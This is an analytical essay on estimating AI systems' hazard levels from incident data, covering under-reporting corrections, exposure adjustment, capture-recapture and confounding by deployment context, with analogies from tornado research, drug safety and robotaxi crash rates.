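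The AI severity scales lack most of the parts of the Enhanced Fujita scale that let surveyors estimate a tornado's wind speed from its damage.

| Part | Tornado scale | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 28 types of object, such as a family house | 13 types of harm |
| Damage steps | Up to ten or so degrees of damage for each object | Five levels for each type of harm |
| Vulnerability | Adjustment for weak or strong construction | None |
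| Strength estimate | Expected wind speed for each degree | None |
| Error range | Lower and upper wind speed for each degree | None |
| "Unknown" grade | EFU, for tornadoes of unknown strength | None |

The tracker has damage steps, but its types of harm are less useful as indicators than a family house is. Engineers have some idea of how much wind a house can withstand, while there is no typical level of resistance to "financial loss". A $2 million fraud is rated 3 whether the money came from a bank with strict controls or from hundreds of pensioners with none, even though defrauding the bank probably took a more capable system.

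The tracker has a field for the harmed parties, with entries such as "children" or "warehouse workers". This is its closest equivalent to the vulnerability classes of the European earthquake scale. It could be a starting point, but it doesn't record what protection those parties had.

The tracker doesn't estimate strength, so it can't give an error range for it. Its confidence rating describes how reliably the reports support its classification, which is separate from uncertainty about strength. A surveyor could be certain that a house lost its roof and still be unsure of the wind speed by 20 mph either way.

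The missing "unknown" grade would be the easiest to add. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a 1 can mean that no such harm occurred or that it went unreported. The tracker stores notes on missing information, but they don't affect the grade. CSET's first scale, *CSETv0* in the AI Incident Database, included an "unclear/unknown" grade, which 16 of about 100 incidents received for overall severity. That scale also counted harm that nearly occurred, so a close call could get the same grade as an accident.

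Defenders of these scales can reply that nobody designed them to measure hazard level. Mylius wanted to help policymakers learn from a growing number of incidents, and Hoffmann and Frase wanted to direct resources to where prevention is most needed. For those purposes, the consequences themselves matter. A government deciding whether to respond to a disaster needs to know how many people died, regardless of whether the AI was powerful or the victims were unprotected. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado include a five-level severity scale among their criteria for this kind of decision.

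A scale that only ranks consequences doesn't need a vulnerability class or a strength estimate, just as a death toll doesn't. It still needs graders who agree, levels without gaps, and a way to distinguish no harm from no information. Ranking consequences also doesn't justify reading a 4 as a sign of a more dangerous system than a 3. An analyst estimating the hazard level would do better to go back to the reports for the number of deaths, the size of the loss and any information about the victims' protection, since the grade discards most of this.

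## Adjusting incident counts for use and for missing reports

To infer a system's hazard level from an incident count, an analyst has to correct the count for exposure and for the reporting rate. Researchers have begun to estimate exposure for AI systems from public data. The best-developed corrections for missing reports come from other fields, such as tornado research and drug safety.

### How many, out of how many

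*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, presents a procedure for working out whether a type of AI harm is becoming more common per use. It starts with a "monitoring question", which specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event to count, and the period. "Are chatbots bad for people in crisis?" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't specify which harmful events to count or which opportunities for harm to divide that count by.

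The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events (H) and the exposure (E) in two successive periods. Each estimate falls into one of four tiers, depending on the available evidence.

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the number, as with mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combined proxies | Several partial sources together support an estimate |
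| 3 | Expert judgement | Public data don't support even a rough estimate, but specialists can give a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstention | The plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

The result is only as certain as the less certain of the two estimates. Incident databases usually give only a lower bound on H, because the true number of events can't be smaller than the number recorded.

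The result depends on whether exposure and harm per exposure (H ÷ E) rose or fell between the two periods.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the analyst can't establish one of the trends, the answer is "Unclassifiable". The labels describe the direction of each trend, not its size, so total harm can grow quickly under "Mitigating" if use grows faster than harm per use falls.

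### Turning rough estimates into probabilities

A small error in an estimate could move a question from one box to another, so Mengesha and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly varied inputs. The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor u. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means that 95% of the random draws fall between 2 million and 8 million. The draws follow a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical in ratios. The program calculates two trends from each set of draws:

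exposure trend = ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

trend in harm per exposure = ln(H₂ ÷ H₁) − ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

A positive number means a rise, and a negative number means a fall. The program counts a draw as Unclassifiable if either trend is within 0.05 of zero, which is a change of less than about 5%.

A final step caps the combined weight of the four boxes so that the result doesn't look too certain. For each of the two trends, the program takes the absolute difference between the share of draws in which the trend rises and the share in which it falls. The cap is the product of the two differences, and the remaining weight goes to Unclassifiable. If exposure rose in 51% of draws and fell in 49%, for example, the cap would be at most 2%. Without the cap, nearly every draw would land in one of the four boxes, even though nobody could tell which way exposure was moving.

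### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns conversations in two periods, 2024 and 2025, in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a harmful event if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not anyone is hurt afterwards. In the four-factor equation, these events are dangerous behaviours rather than harm.

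No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate. They started from published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025), assumed 18% were in the US, and used web traffic to add users of other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every chatbot in every week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

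They estimated the harmful share from OpenAI's published test results, assuming that 60% of such conversations got an undesired reply until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Average share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

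Harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while exposure tripled, so the classification is "Mitigating". The paper gives the change in harm per exposure as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but that fraction equals about 1.8, which would mean that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation. The correct fraction is 1.7/3, or about 0.56 using unrounded figures, so the error doesn't affect the classification.

The uncertainty factors were 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With these factors, exposure rises in almost every draw, while harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The difference, 68 percentage points, is the weight available to the four boxes. The published weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable.

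### How much of the result is OpenAI's own test

The analysts estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. The fall in harm per conversation, from 60% to 33%, is therefore OpenAI's test results averaged over the months of each year. If the analysts had assumed a constant share, harm and exposure would both have tripled, and harm per conversation would have stayed flat.

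The example uses a developer's measurement of how its models behave to calculate how much harmful behaviour to expect, so it can't show that a system's hazard level can be inferred from the harm it causes.

The incident databases don't provide an independent check either. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024, each an individual suicide, and 12 for 2025, which together cover an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful events. Nearly all of the increase in harmful events comes from two entries that summarise a wider pattern, one of which is based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. In the OECD's monitor, the researchers found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, one event remained for 2024 and four for 2025.

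The result depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it selected the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The true share of undesired replies in 2024 was therefore probably well below 60%, and the 2.4 million figure is probably too high.

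Mengesha and colleagues reasonably answer that a stable bias cancels in a trend. If the tests made every model look ten times worse than it is in ordinary use, the ratio between two models would still be right. But the bias may not be stable. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built tests of this kind around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall, but failed on different cases, would score higher on such a test. OpenAI's several measurements of self-harm conversations also give different sizes for the improvement.

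| Measurement | Models compared | Undesired or unsafe replies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares assumed in the worked example | GPT-4o and October 2025 GPT-5 | 60% → 8% | 87% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o and October 2025 GPT-5 | not given | 52% |
| Automated test, over 1,000 difficult conversations | August and October 2025 GPT-5 | 23% → 9% | 61% |
| Automated test, self-harm intent | August and October 2025 GPT-5 | 12.6% → 6.7% | 47% |
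| Automated test, self-harm instructions | August and October 2025 GPT-5 | 19.5% → 11.0% | 44% |
| Estimate from real use | Before and after the 2025 updates | not given | 65% |

All six estimates show an improvement, and the one from real use doesn't rely on hand-picked test cases, so there is good evidence that ChatGPT improved during 2025. But the classification depends on the size of the improvement. If the undesired share had fallen by 52%, the clinicians' figure, from August 2025 onwards, the average for the year would have been about 42% instead of 33%. With the same uncertainty factors, Unclassifiable would then have the largest weight, at about 55%, and Mitigating would have about a third.

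The calculation is also weak because it assumes that every competitor's chatbot improved at the same times and by the same amounts as OpenAI's. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. Character-based companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may not have improved at all.

### Harms with no visible denominator

The framework's results are firmest where the law requires reports, as it does for crashes of automated cars. It produces no result for the examples of cyberattacks, wrongful arrests and deepfake scams.

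For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues used an annual survey of breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Among large firms, 87% of the recorded security incidents in the first period and 96% in the second were successful breaches. Attackers surely fail more often than these figures suggest, but firms probably deal with failed attacks internally, so the survey leaves out the attempts that would make up the exposure.

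It is similarly hard to estimate how often a face-recognition search produces a mistaken match that leads to a wrongful arrest. Campaigners have documented about two such arrests a year, and US federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody has compiled the number of searches by state and local police, who use the technology most.

The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud, which includes deepfake investment scams, in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mention AI, though many more may have involved it. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. At that rate, there are about 20 victims for each complaint. The number of scam attempts is unknown, so even a good estimate of the number of victims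 would not show whether each attempt had become more dangerous.

### Two explanations for one count

The fraud surveys show how large the correction for missing reports can be. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and an entry in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If each filter let through 70% of the events that reached it, about 12% of harmful events would enter the database.

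We can't work out this percentage from the count alone. Twenty recorded incidents could be 10% of 200 events or 50% of 40. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) addresses the same problem in residents' reports to city agencies, where a street with unreported flooding looks just like a street that didn't flood. Its model assumes that neighbouring places flood together, so if residents reported flooding on the streets either side, a street with no reports probably flooded too. AI incidents have no obvious equivalent of neighbouring streets, but if an AI model's English-speaking users report a failure and its Portuguese-speaking users don't, the failure might still have affected both groups.

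Reporting rates for the same kind of event also vary widely between places. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites research in which French police recorded 37.7% of road casualties. In Hyderabad, India, only 2.3% of people who went to a clinic with a non-fatal road injury appeared in police records.

Comparing a database with itself over time avoids the problem only if the reporting rate stays the same. Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested this for self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state received up to 22 reports a month, while the AIID, which relies mostly on the news, gained zero to four incidents a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was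 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which could easily be chance.

When the researchers sorted the months into six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated", the two sources gave the same phase for 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. This casts doubt on trends inferred from the AIID, but it doesn't prove that the reporting rate was unstable. Monthly counts this small vary a lot by chance. The two sources were also partly counting different things, since the AIID includes some incidents outside California and probably omits most minor bumps.

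Deepfake incidents have no mandatory reports, and Abraham and colleagues tried to correct their counts for publicity. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake" and exposure by the popularity of eight software projects. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already jumped in March 2022. The adjustment is risky because attention is partly a result of harm. If a wave of real scams makes people search for the word, adjusting for searches also removes some of those scams from the adjusted count.

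### How tornado researchers break the tie

Meteorologists have the same two explanations for a low tornado count in an empty county. Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency*, separate them with an anchor, a group of places where they assume that people report every tornado. They divided the central United States into squares 10 km across and used the tornado reports from 1975 to 2018. For each square i, the model is:

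expected reports = λᵢ × Rᵢ

Rᵢ = R_min + (1 − R_min) × exp(−β × Pᵢ)

Pᵢ = P_max − log₁₀(Dᵢ), or 0 if that is negative

Here λᵢ is the true expected number of tornadoes, Rᵢ the reporting rate and Dᵢ the number of people per square kilometre. Where density is above the threshold, Pᵢ is 0 and the reporting rate is 100%. As density falls below the threshold, the reporting rate falls towards a minimum, R_min, and β determines how quickly. The actual number of reports varies randomly around the expected number of reports, with extra variation because tornadoes often come in outbreaks.

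The researchers used the data to estimate both the threshold, at about 100 people per square kilometre (P_max = 2), and R_min, at 26%. If β were 1, to take an illustrative value, the reporting rate would be 53% at 10 people per square kilometre and 36% at one. Five reports from squares with one person per square kilometre would then suggest about 14 tornadoes.

A fourth equation describes how tornado frequency varies across the region:

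λᵢ = exp(β₀ + νᵢ)

β₀ sets the overall level and νᵢ the regional differences, such as those between the Great Plains and the Southeast. The model allows only regional differences that are unrelated to population density. Without this restriction, it could explain a cluster of reports around a city by supposing that more tornadoes really happen there.

| | Recorded per year | Share recorded | Estimated true number per year |
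|---|---|---|---|
| All tornadoes | 680 | 45% | 1,544 (1,440–1,648) |
| Strong tornadoes (category 2 or higher) | 111 | 34% | 329 (248–428) |

The percentage is lower for strong tornadoes, even though people are more likely to notice them. A strong tornado counts as recorded only if it is both reported and correctly rated, and in open country it often hits nothing that would show its strength. Serious AI incidents could be missed in the same two ways, since a database may omit them or list them as trivial.

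The estimate for strong tornadoes is probably still too low. The model assumes that every rating in towns is correct, but surveyors underrate some tornadoes even there. Radar measurements by Wurman and colleagues suggest that the underrating is substantial. On the Great Plains, however, the model may overcorrect, because storm chasers and long views make reporting better there than the population alone would suggest. An earlier study in Canada put the threshold for complete reporting at only six or seven people per square kilometre, but Potvin and colleagues suspect that it failed to separate how often tornadoes are reported from how often they occur.

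It was harder to separate changes in the reporting rate from changes in the true number of tornadoes. When the researchers added a time trend to the model, it predicted the same reports whether they applied the trend to the reporting rate or to the number of tornadoes. When they applied it to the number of tornadoes, the true number appeared to have nearly doubled since 1975. They instead fitted the original model to five-year periods. The threshold for complete reporting fluctuated implausibly when they let it differ between periods, so they fixed it at its value for 1975–2018. With the threshold fixed, they estimated that the reporting rate had roughly doubled and found no significant trend in the true number.

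### What could anchor AI incident reports

An AI anchor would need a place or group where someone knows the true number of events. Four sources might nearly meet this requirement for particular kinds of harm.

| Possible anchor | What it could count almost fully | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Collisions of self-driving test cars in California | Most other harms, because few laws require public reports |
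| Court filings | Lawsuits over deaths or injuries | Victims who never sue, or who settle first |
| Audited logs | Dangerous replies in a random sample of conversations | What the user did next |
| Surveys | Losses that victims notice and remember | Deaths, and harm that victims don't connect with AI |

Court filings are the weakest of these. They record every lawsuit, but the share of injured people who sue is itself an unknown reporting rate that probably depends on money, publicity and the country's legal system.

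Surveys are better suited to fraud. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults whether they had lost money to a scam, whether they thought AI was involved, and whether they had told anyone. This would give a reporting rate like the 4.8% figure, but for current scams.

Audited logs look most promising for chatbots because they include conversations that nobody complained about, but they need careful checking when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) discuss suicidal plans, and software finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag about 6,300 people, about four times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in its own estimates. Auditors could correct for it by reading a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations. *Counting the Uncounted*, which uses a single source, similarly checks crash reports that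 its software had not flagged.

The US Food and Drug Administration has taken a comparable step by supplementing voluntary reports of side effects with its Sentinel system, which uses health insurance claims. These claims include a patient's illness whether or not anyone suspected the drug of causing it.

An anchor, such as an audit in one country, helps with other cases only if the analyst knows how reporting differs elsewhere. Suppose the audit finds 400 harmful events and a database lists 20 of them, a reporting rate of 5%. In a second country, the database lists ten. If the reporting rate there is also 5%, the true number is 200, but if it is 1%, the true number is 1,000. Tornado researchers can use population density to estimate how reporting differs between places. An analyst of AI incidents might try the users' language or the number of technology journalists, but would first need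 audits in several countries to see whether either predicts the reporting rate.

The countries with the best reporting may also differ from others in how the system behaves or how people use it. Tornadoes are about as likely to hit a town as an equal area of countryside nearby, so the true rate in town can be used to estimate the rate outside it. But developers may well test chatbots most thoroughly in English, and a low rate of dangerous replies to American users would then be a poor guide to the rate for users in Hyderabad.

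### Estimating the missing cases from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists devised it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of cases on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

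Suppose lawyers have listed 40 chatbot injuries and a news-based database lists 60, with 12 on both. The database contains 30% of the lawyers' cases, so it probably contains about 30% of all cases, which would put the total at about 200. The two lists together have 88, so about 112 are missing from both.

According to a review cited in *Counting the Uncounted*, the two assumptions that fail most often are that the lists are independent and that every case is equally easy to find. AI incident lists would probably violate both. If journalists find their stories in court filings, the overlap might be 30 instead of 12, and the estimate would fall from 200 to 80. The AIID and the OECD's monitor draw on much of the same news, so they wouldn't be independent either. Dramatic cases tend to appear on every list and quiet ones on none, which also makes the estimate too low.

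Correcting for missing cases can change a comparison between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) covers ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel from the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded incidence was 0.57 per 100,000 a year for those who deployed to the war and 0.38 for those who did not. After correction, they were 0.76 and 0.44, so the ratio between the groups rose from 1.5 to 1.7. The same could happen with two AI models if one model's failures were harder to notice.

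There appears to be no published capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The closest work, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs. The 95% interval contained the true number, known from a separate ledger, in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had planned 300 runs but set 23 aside as unreliable. Counting those as failures lowers the share to 90%, which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it.

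In simulations, the method could also fail without warning. When the actions that one source could not record were a fifth more likely than others to be missing from the remaining sources, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The interval was hardly wider than before, so an analyst would have had no reason to doubt it. Theodoro had a ledger that revealed the error, but no such ledger exists for AI incidents.

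Repeated reports of the same event can also be used to estimate under-reporting. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate complaints to city agencies in New York and Chicago to estimate how readily residents report problems, without knowing the true number of problems. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the agency knows it is there, and how quickly others report it shows how likely such a tree is to go unreported.

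This method is poorly suited to the AIID, even though the database stores several reports for each incident, because news outlets copy one another and a second article is often a result of the first. Abraham and colleagues counted 1,114 reports of 296 deepfake incidents, or 3.8 each. If reports arrived independently and at the same rate for every incident, only about 2.5% of incidents would have no report, and the database would be nearly complete. That is hard to believe, because many deepfakes are scams and few fraud victims complain to anyone. The method would be more suitable for complaints sent privately to a developer, since users can't see each other's complaints.

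### Comparing two models without knowing the reporting rate

Drug-safety researchers often use methods that don't require estimating the reporting rate. Their databases contain reports of side effects but little information about how many people took each drug. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes several methods that compare the number of reports mentioning both a drug and a side effect with the number expected if the two were unrelated. One of the simplest is the reporting odds ratio.

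An invented example with two AI models shows how it works.

| | Reports of dangerous medical advice | All other reports of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 40 | b = 160 |
| Model Y | c = 30 | d = 470 |

The reporting odds ratio is (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d), or ad ÷ bc, which here is 3.9. The odds that a report concerns medical advice are about four times as high for X as for Y. The approximate 95% interval is:

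exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

This gives 2.4 to 6.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Some differences in use and reporting cancel out of the ratio. If X has twice as many users, or journalists watch it twice as closely, both of its numbers double and the ratio is still 3.9. The ratio also stays the same if people report bad medical advice three times as readily as other harms, whichever model gave it, because both numbers in the first column triple. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know either model's exposure or overall reporting rate.

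A bias that affects only one cell does not cancel out of the ratio. If a newspaper ran a story about X's medical advice and its readers then sent in 40 more reports of the same problem, the ratio would double to 7.8. Tan and colleagues list selection bias and confounding among the limits of such databases, and conclude that researchers can use the reports to find associations but not to establish causes.

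The ratio also depends on non-medical harms. If the developer fixed most of X's non-medical faults, so that b fell from 160 to 40, the ratio would rise to 15.7 even though X would be safer and its medical advice no worse. If X were twice as dangerous as Y in every respect, the ratio would be 1. The ratio therefore can't measure how hazardous a model is, only whether its failures are disproportionately of one kind.

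Small numbers would limit its use for now. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a search for drugs linked to muscle breakdown, counts a result as a signal only if the drug has more than 100 reports of the condition, the interval lies entirely above 1 and the result also passes a separate significance test. Model X, with 40 reports, would not qualify. The AIID has fewer than 2,000 incident IDs, so few combinations of one model and one harm are likely to exceed 100.

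Even with thousands of reports, the ratio of 3.9 could come from a difference in how people use the two models. Patients might ask X about their symptoms while programmers use Y to write code. X would then have more opportunities to give dangerous medical advice, and the ratio would be high even if both models answered every medical question identically.

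## Separating the system's effect from its deployment context

The same model can have very different harm rates in two products because its harm rate depends on its deployment context, meaning the users, tools, permissions, safeguards, oversight and targets around it. Pharmacists who ask it about doses will catch many mistakes that teenagers would probably miss. If the model can only suggest changes to a file, a person has to approve each deletion, but an agent with full access can delete the file immediately.

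### How the context becomes linked to the model

Companies, users and attackers choose the context partly according to the model. This makes context a bigger problem than if it varied at random between models, because random differences would average out over many products. Researchers show such links in causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, one arrow runs from the model's hazard level to harm and another from the context to harm. The bias in inferring hazard from harm depends on what connects the context to the model.

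In confounding, another factor affects both the choice of model and the harm. In mediation, the hazard level affects the context, which affects the harm. Selection bias arises when the model influences which cases enter the data.

| Part of the context | Invented example | Bias | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' vulnerability | A company with little money builds an app for lonely teenagers on the cheapest model and hires no moderators | Confounding | The cheap model looks too dangerous |
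| Tools and permissions | A company lets only its most reliable agent delete files without asking | Mediation | The reliable agent looks too dangerous |
| Safeguards | A developer puts its strongest filters on its most dangerous model | Mediation | The dangerous model looks too safe |
| Human checks | Nurses stop reading a chatbot's answers closely after a thousand good ones | Mediation | The reliable chatbot looks too dangerous |
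| Targets | Criminals with a weak model attack only poorly defended companies | Selection bias | The weak model looks too capable |

The last bias can hide a large difference in skill between models, since criminals using a weak model against small shops may succeed as often as criminals using a strong one against banks. To correct for it, an analyst would need to group targets by how vulnerable they are, much as earthquake surveyors do with buildings.

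An analyst should always remove confounding, but whether to remove mediation by safeguards depends on the question. A hospital choosing between two finished products wants to know how much harm each causes with its safeguards on, so the estimate should include their effect. A hazard level, however, describes the model in a fixed standard setting, so estimating it requires holding the safeguards constant.

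### When precautions follow the danger

Safeguards are the hardest part of the context to correct for, because developers have good reason to put the strongest ones on the most dangerous models. Suppose model A would cause 10 harms per million uses without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 95% of them. Model B causes 2 per million and has no safeguards. If every harm is recorded, the incident rates are 0.5 per million for A and 2 per million for B. Judged by these rates, B looks four times as dangerous as A, but A would cause five times as many harms as B if neither had safeguards.

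Medical researchers call a related problem confounding by indication. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on those drugs may die more often than others even if the drugs work. Safeguards can look bad for the same reason. If model C would cause 100 harms per million uses without safeguards, and its safeguards also stop 95% of them, it still causes 5, more than the unprotected B. Someone who compared only B and C might conclude that safeguards make models more dangerous.

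If the analyst knows what share of harms the safeguards stop, the correction is simple:

harm rate without safeguards = recorded harm rate ÷ (1 − share stopped)

For A this gives 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. But the answer is very sensitive to the share when the safeguards are good.

| Share of harms stopped | Estimated rate for A without safeguards (per million uses) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 90% | 5 |
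| 95% | 10 |
| 99% | 50 |

A is more dangerous than B if A's safeguards stop more than 75% of harms, so an analyst could be fairly confident that A is more dangerous with little idea by how much. The analyst usually has to take the share of harms stopped from the developer's tests, and real attackers may be more persistent than the testers. If the tests put the share at 99% and the true figure was 95%, the estimate for A would be five times too high. Safeguards also deter people. If criminals expect A to refuse and go elsewhere, A's harm rate falls, but a test of blocked requests doesn't measure this effect.

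Statistical adjustment alone can't solve this. To estimate the effect of safeguards from incident records, an analyst needs similar models with and without them. If every dangerous model has strong safeguards and every mild model has none, the records contain no such pair. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. A developer could create overlap by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, but doing so to get a better estimate would be irresponsible.

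Precautions are some evidence of danger, because a developer that restricts a model gives up revenue, which suggests that it takes the risk seriously. But this is evidence of what the developer believes, and a company might also restrict a model because it is short of computing power or wants publicity.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in 2026 are a real example of precautions increasing with danger. In April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, let an attacker crash any machine running that system. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others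 that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. In a later update, Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

If nobody had reported a criminal attack using Mythos Preview that spring, that would have been very weak evidence about its hacking ability, because criminals were not supposed to have access to it. Anyone could use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as its next-best model, but it scored well below Mythos Preview on a test of hacking skill.

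On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model, went to the general public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

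In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody tried to evade them. Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block hacking requests, so it could have more recorded break-ins per million uses than Fable 5 even though it is much worse at hacking. This would be the same reversal as in the example of models A and B, but no published incident counts confirm it.

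Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for the same model, so they have the same hazard level in any fixed setting. If a method for inferring hazard levels from incidents gives them different results, it has failed to remove the effect of context.

Incident reports about Fable 5 need to record which model wrote the answer. Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger the safeguards, but these would include most of the sessions where someone sought help with an attack. If an attack followed such a session, Opus 4.8 may have written the answer, in which case a report that named only Fable 5 would assign the harm to the wrong model.

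Precautions can raise the number of recorded incidents as well as lower it. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help it detect misuse, so it may notice a larger share of harmful uses than it does for less hazardous models.

### Comparisons that can help

The most reliable comparison is to put two models in the same product and assign users to them at random. Over a million uses each without safeguards, model A would cause 10 harms on average and model B would cause 2. If the models were equally dangerous, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Exposing users to A without protection would be hard to justify, so the company might give both models the safeguards that prevent 95% of harms. It would then need 20 million uses of each model to expect the same counts.

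Randomly assigning users to models isolates the model's effect only if everything else is the same, including how well the safeguards work on each model. Fable 5's safeguards would undermine this comparison. If a product sent every flagged request to Opus 4.8, regardless of the assigned model, the experiment would compare Opus 4.8 with itself on most of the requests relevant to harm.

Comparing one model across many products measures the effect of the deployment context instead. If two models share at least one product, analysts can combine the results. In this invented example, the numbers are harms per million uses.

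| | Clinic app | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 10 |
| Model B | 3 | not used |

Model A causes ten times as much harm in the consumer app as in the clinic app, so we would expect B to cause about 30 there. This assumes that the context multiplies every model's harm by the same factor. That assumption would fail if the clinic's nurses were good at catching A's mistakes but not B's.

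A staged rollout gives a new model to some users before others. If harms per million uses rise from 4 to 7 in the group with the new model and from 4 to 5 in the group still waiting, the estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, or 2 harms per million uses. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the new model. Developers often violate this condition by starting with the users they trust most, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

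When a company suddenly replaces a model, researchers can compare harm among the same users before and after the change. This comparison isolates the model's effect only if nothing else changed at that moment and the harm appears quickly. The company's reason for the change also matters, because if it replaced the model after an unusually bad month, the next month would probably have been better anyway.

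A sudden withdrawal, such as Fable 5's, works in the same way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. If it had been causing some type of harm, that harm should have fallen in late June and then risen again. This comparison is limited because the model had been public for only three days before the cut-off, many users could switch to other models, and Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier.

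Researchers can also test for hidden differences between groups of users by looking at outcomes the model could not have affected. For example, users of one medical chatbot might have more overdoses than users of another. If they also had more overdoses in the year before either chatbot existed, the two groups probably differed from the start. This test assumes that the differences between the groups would have affected the earlier overdoses too. Similar overdose rates before the launch are reassuring, but a difference could have appeared later.

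### Crash rates of driverless cars

Automated driving is the best-measured case of separating a system's effect from its deployment context. Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table shows the number of vehicles in crashes with any reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault.

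| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
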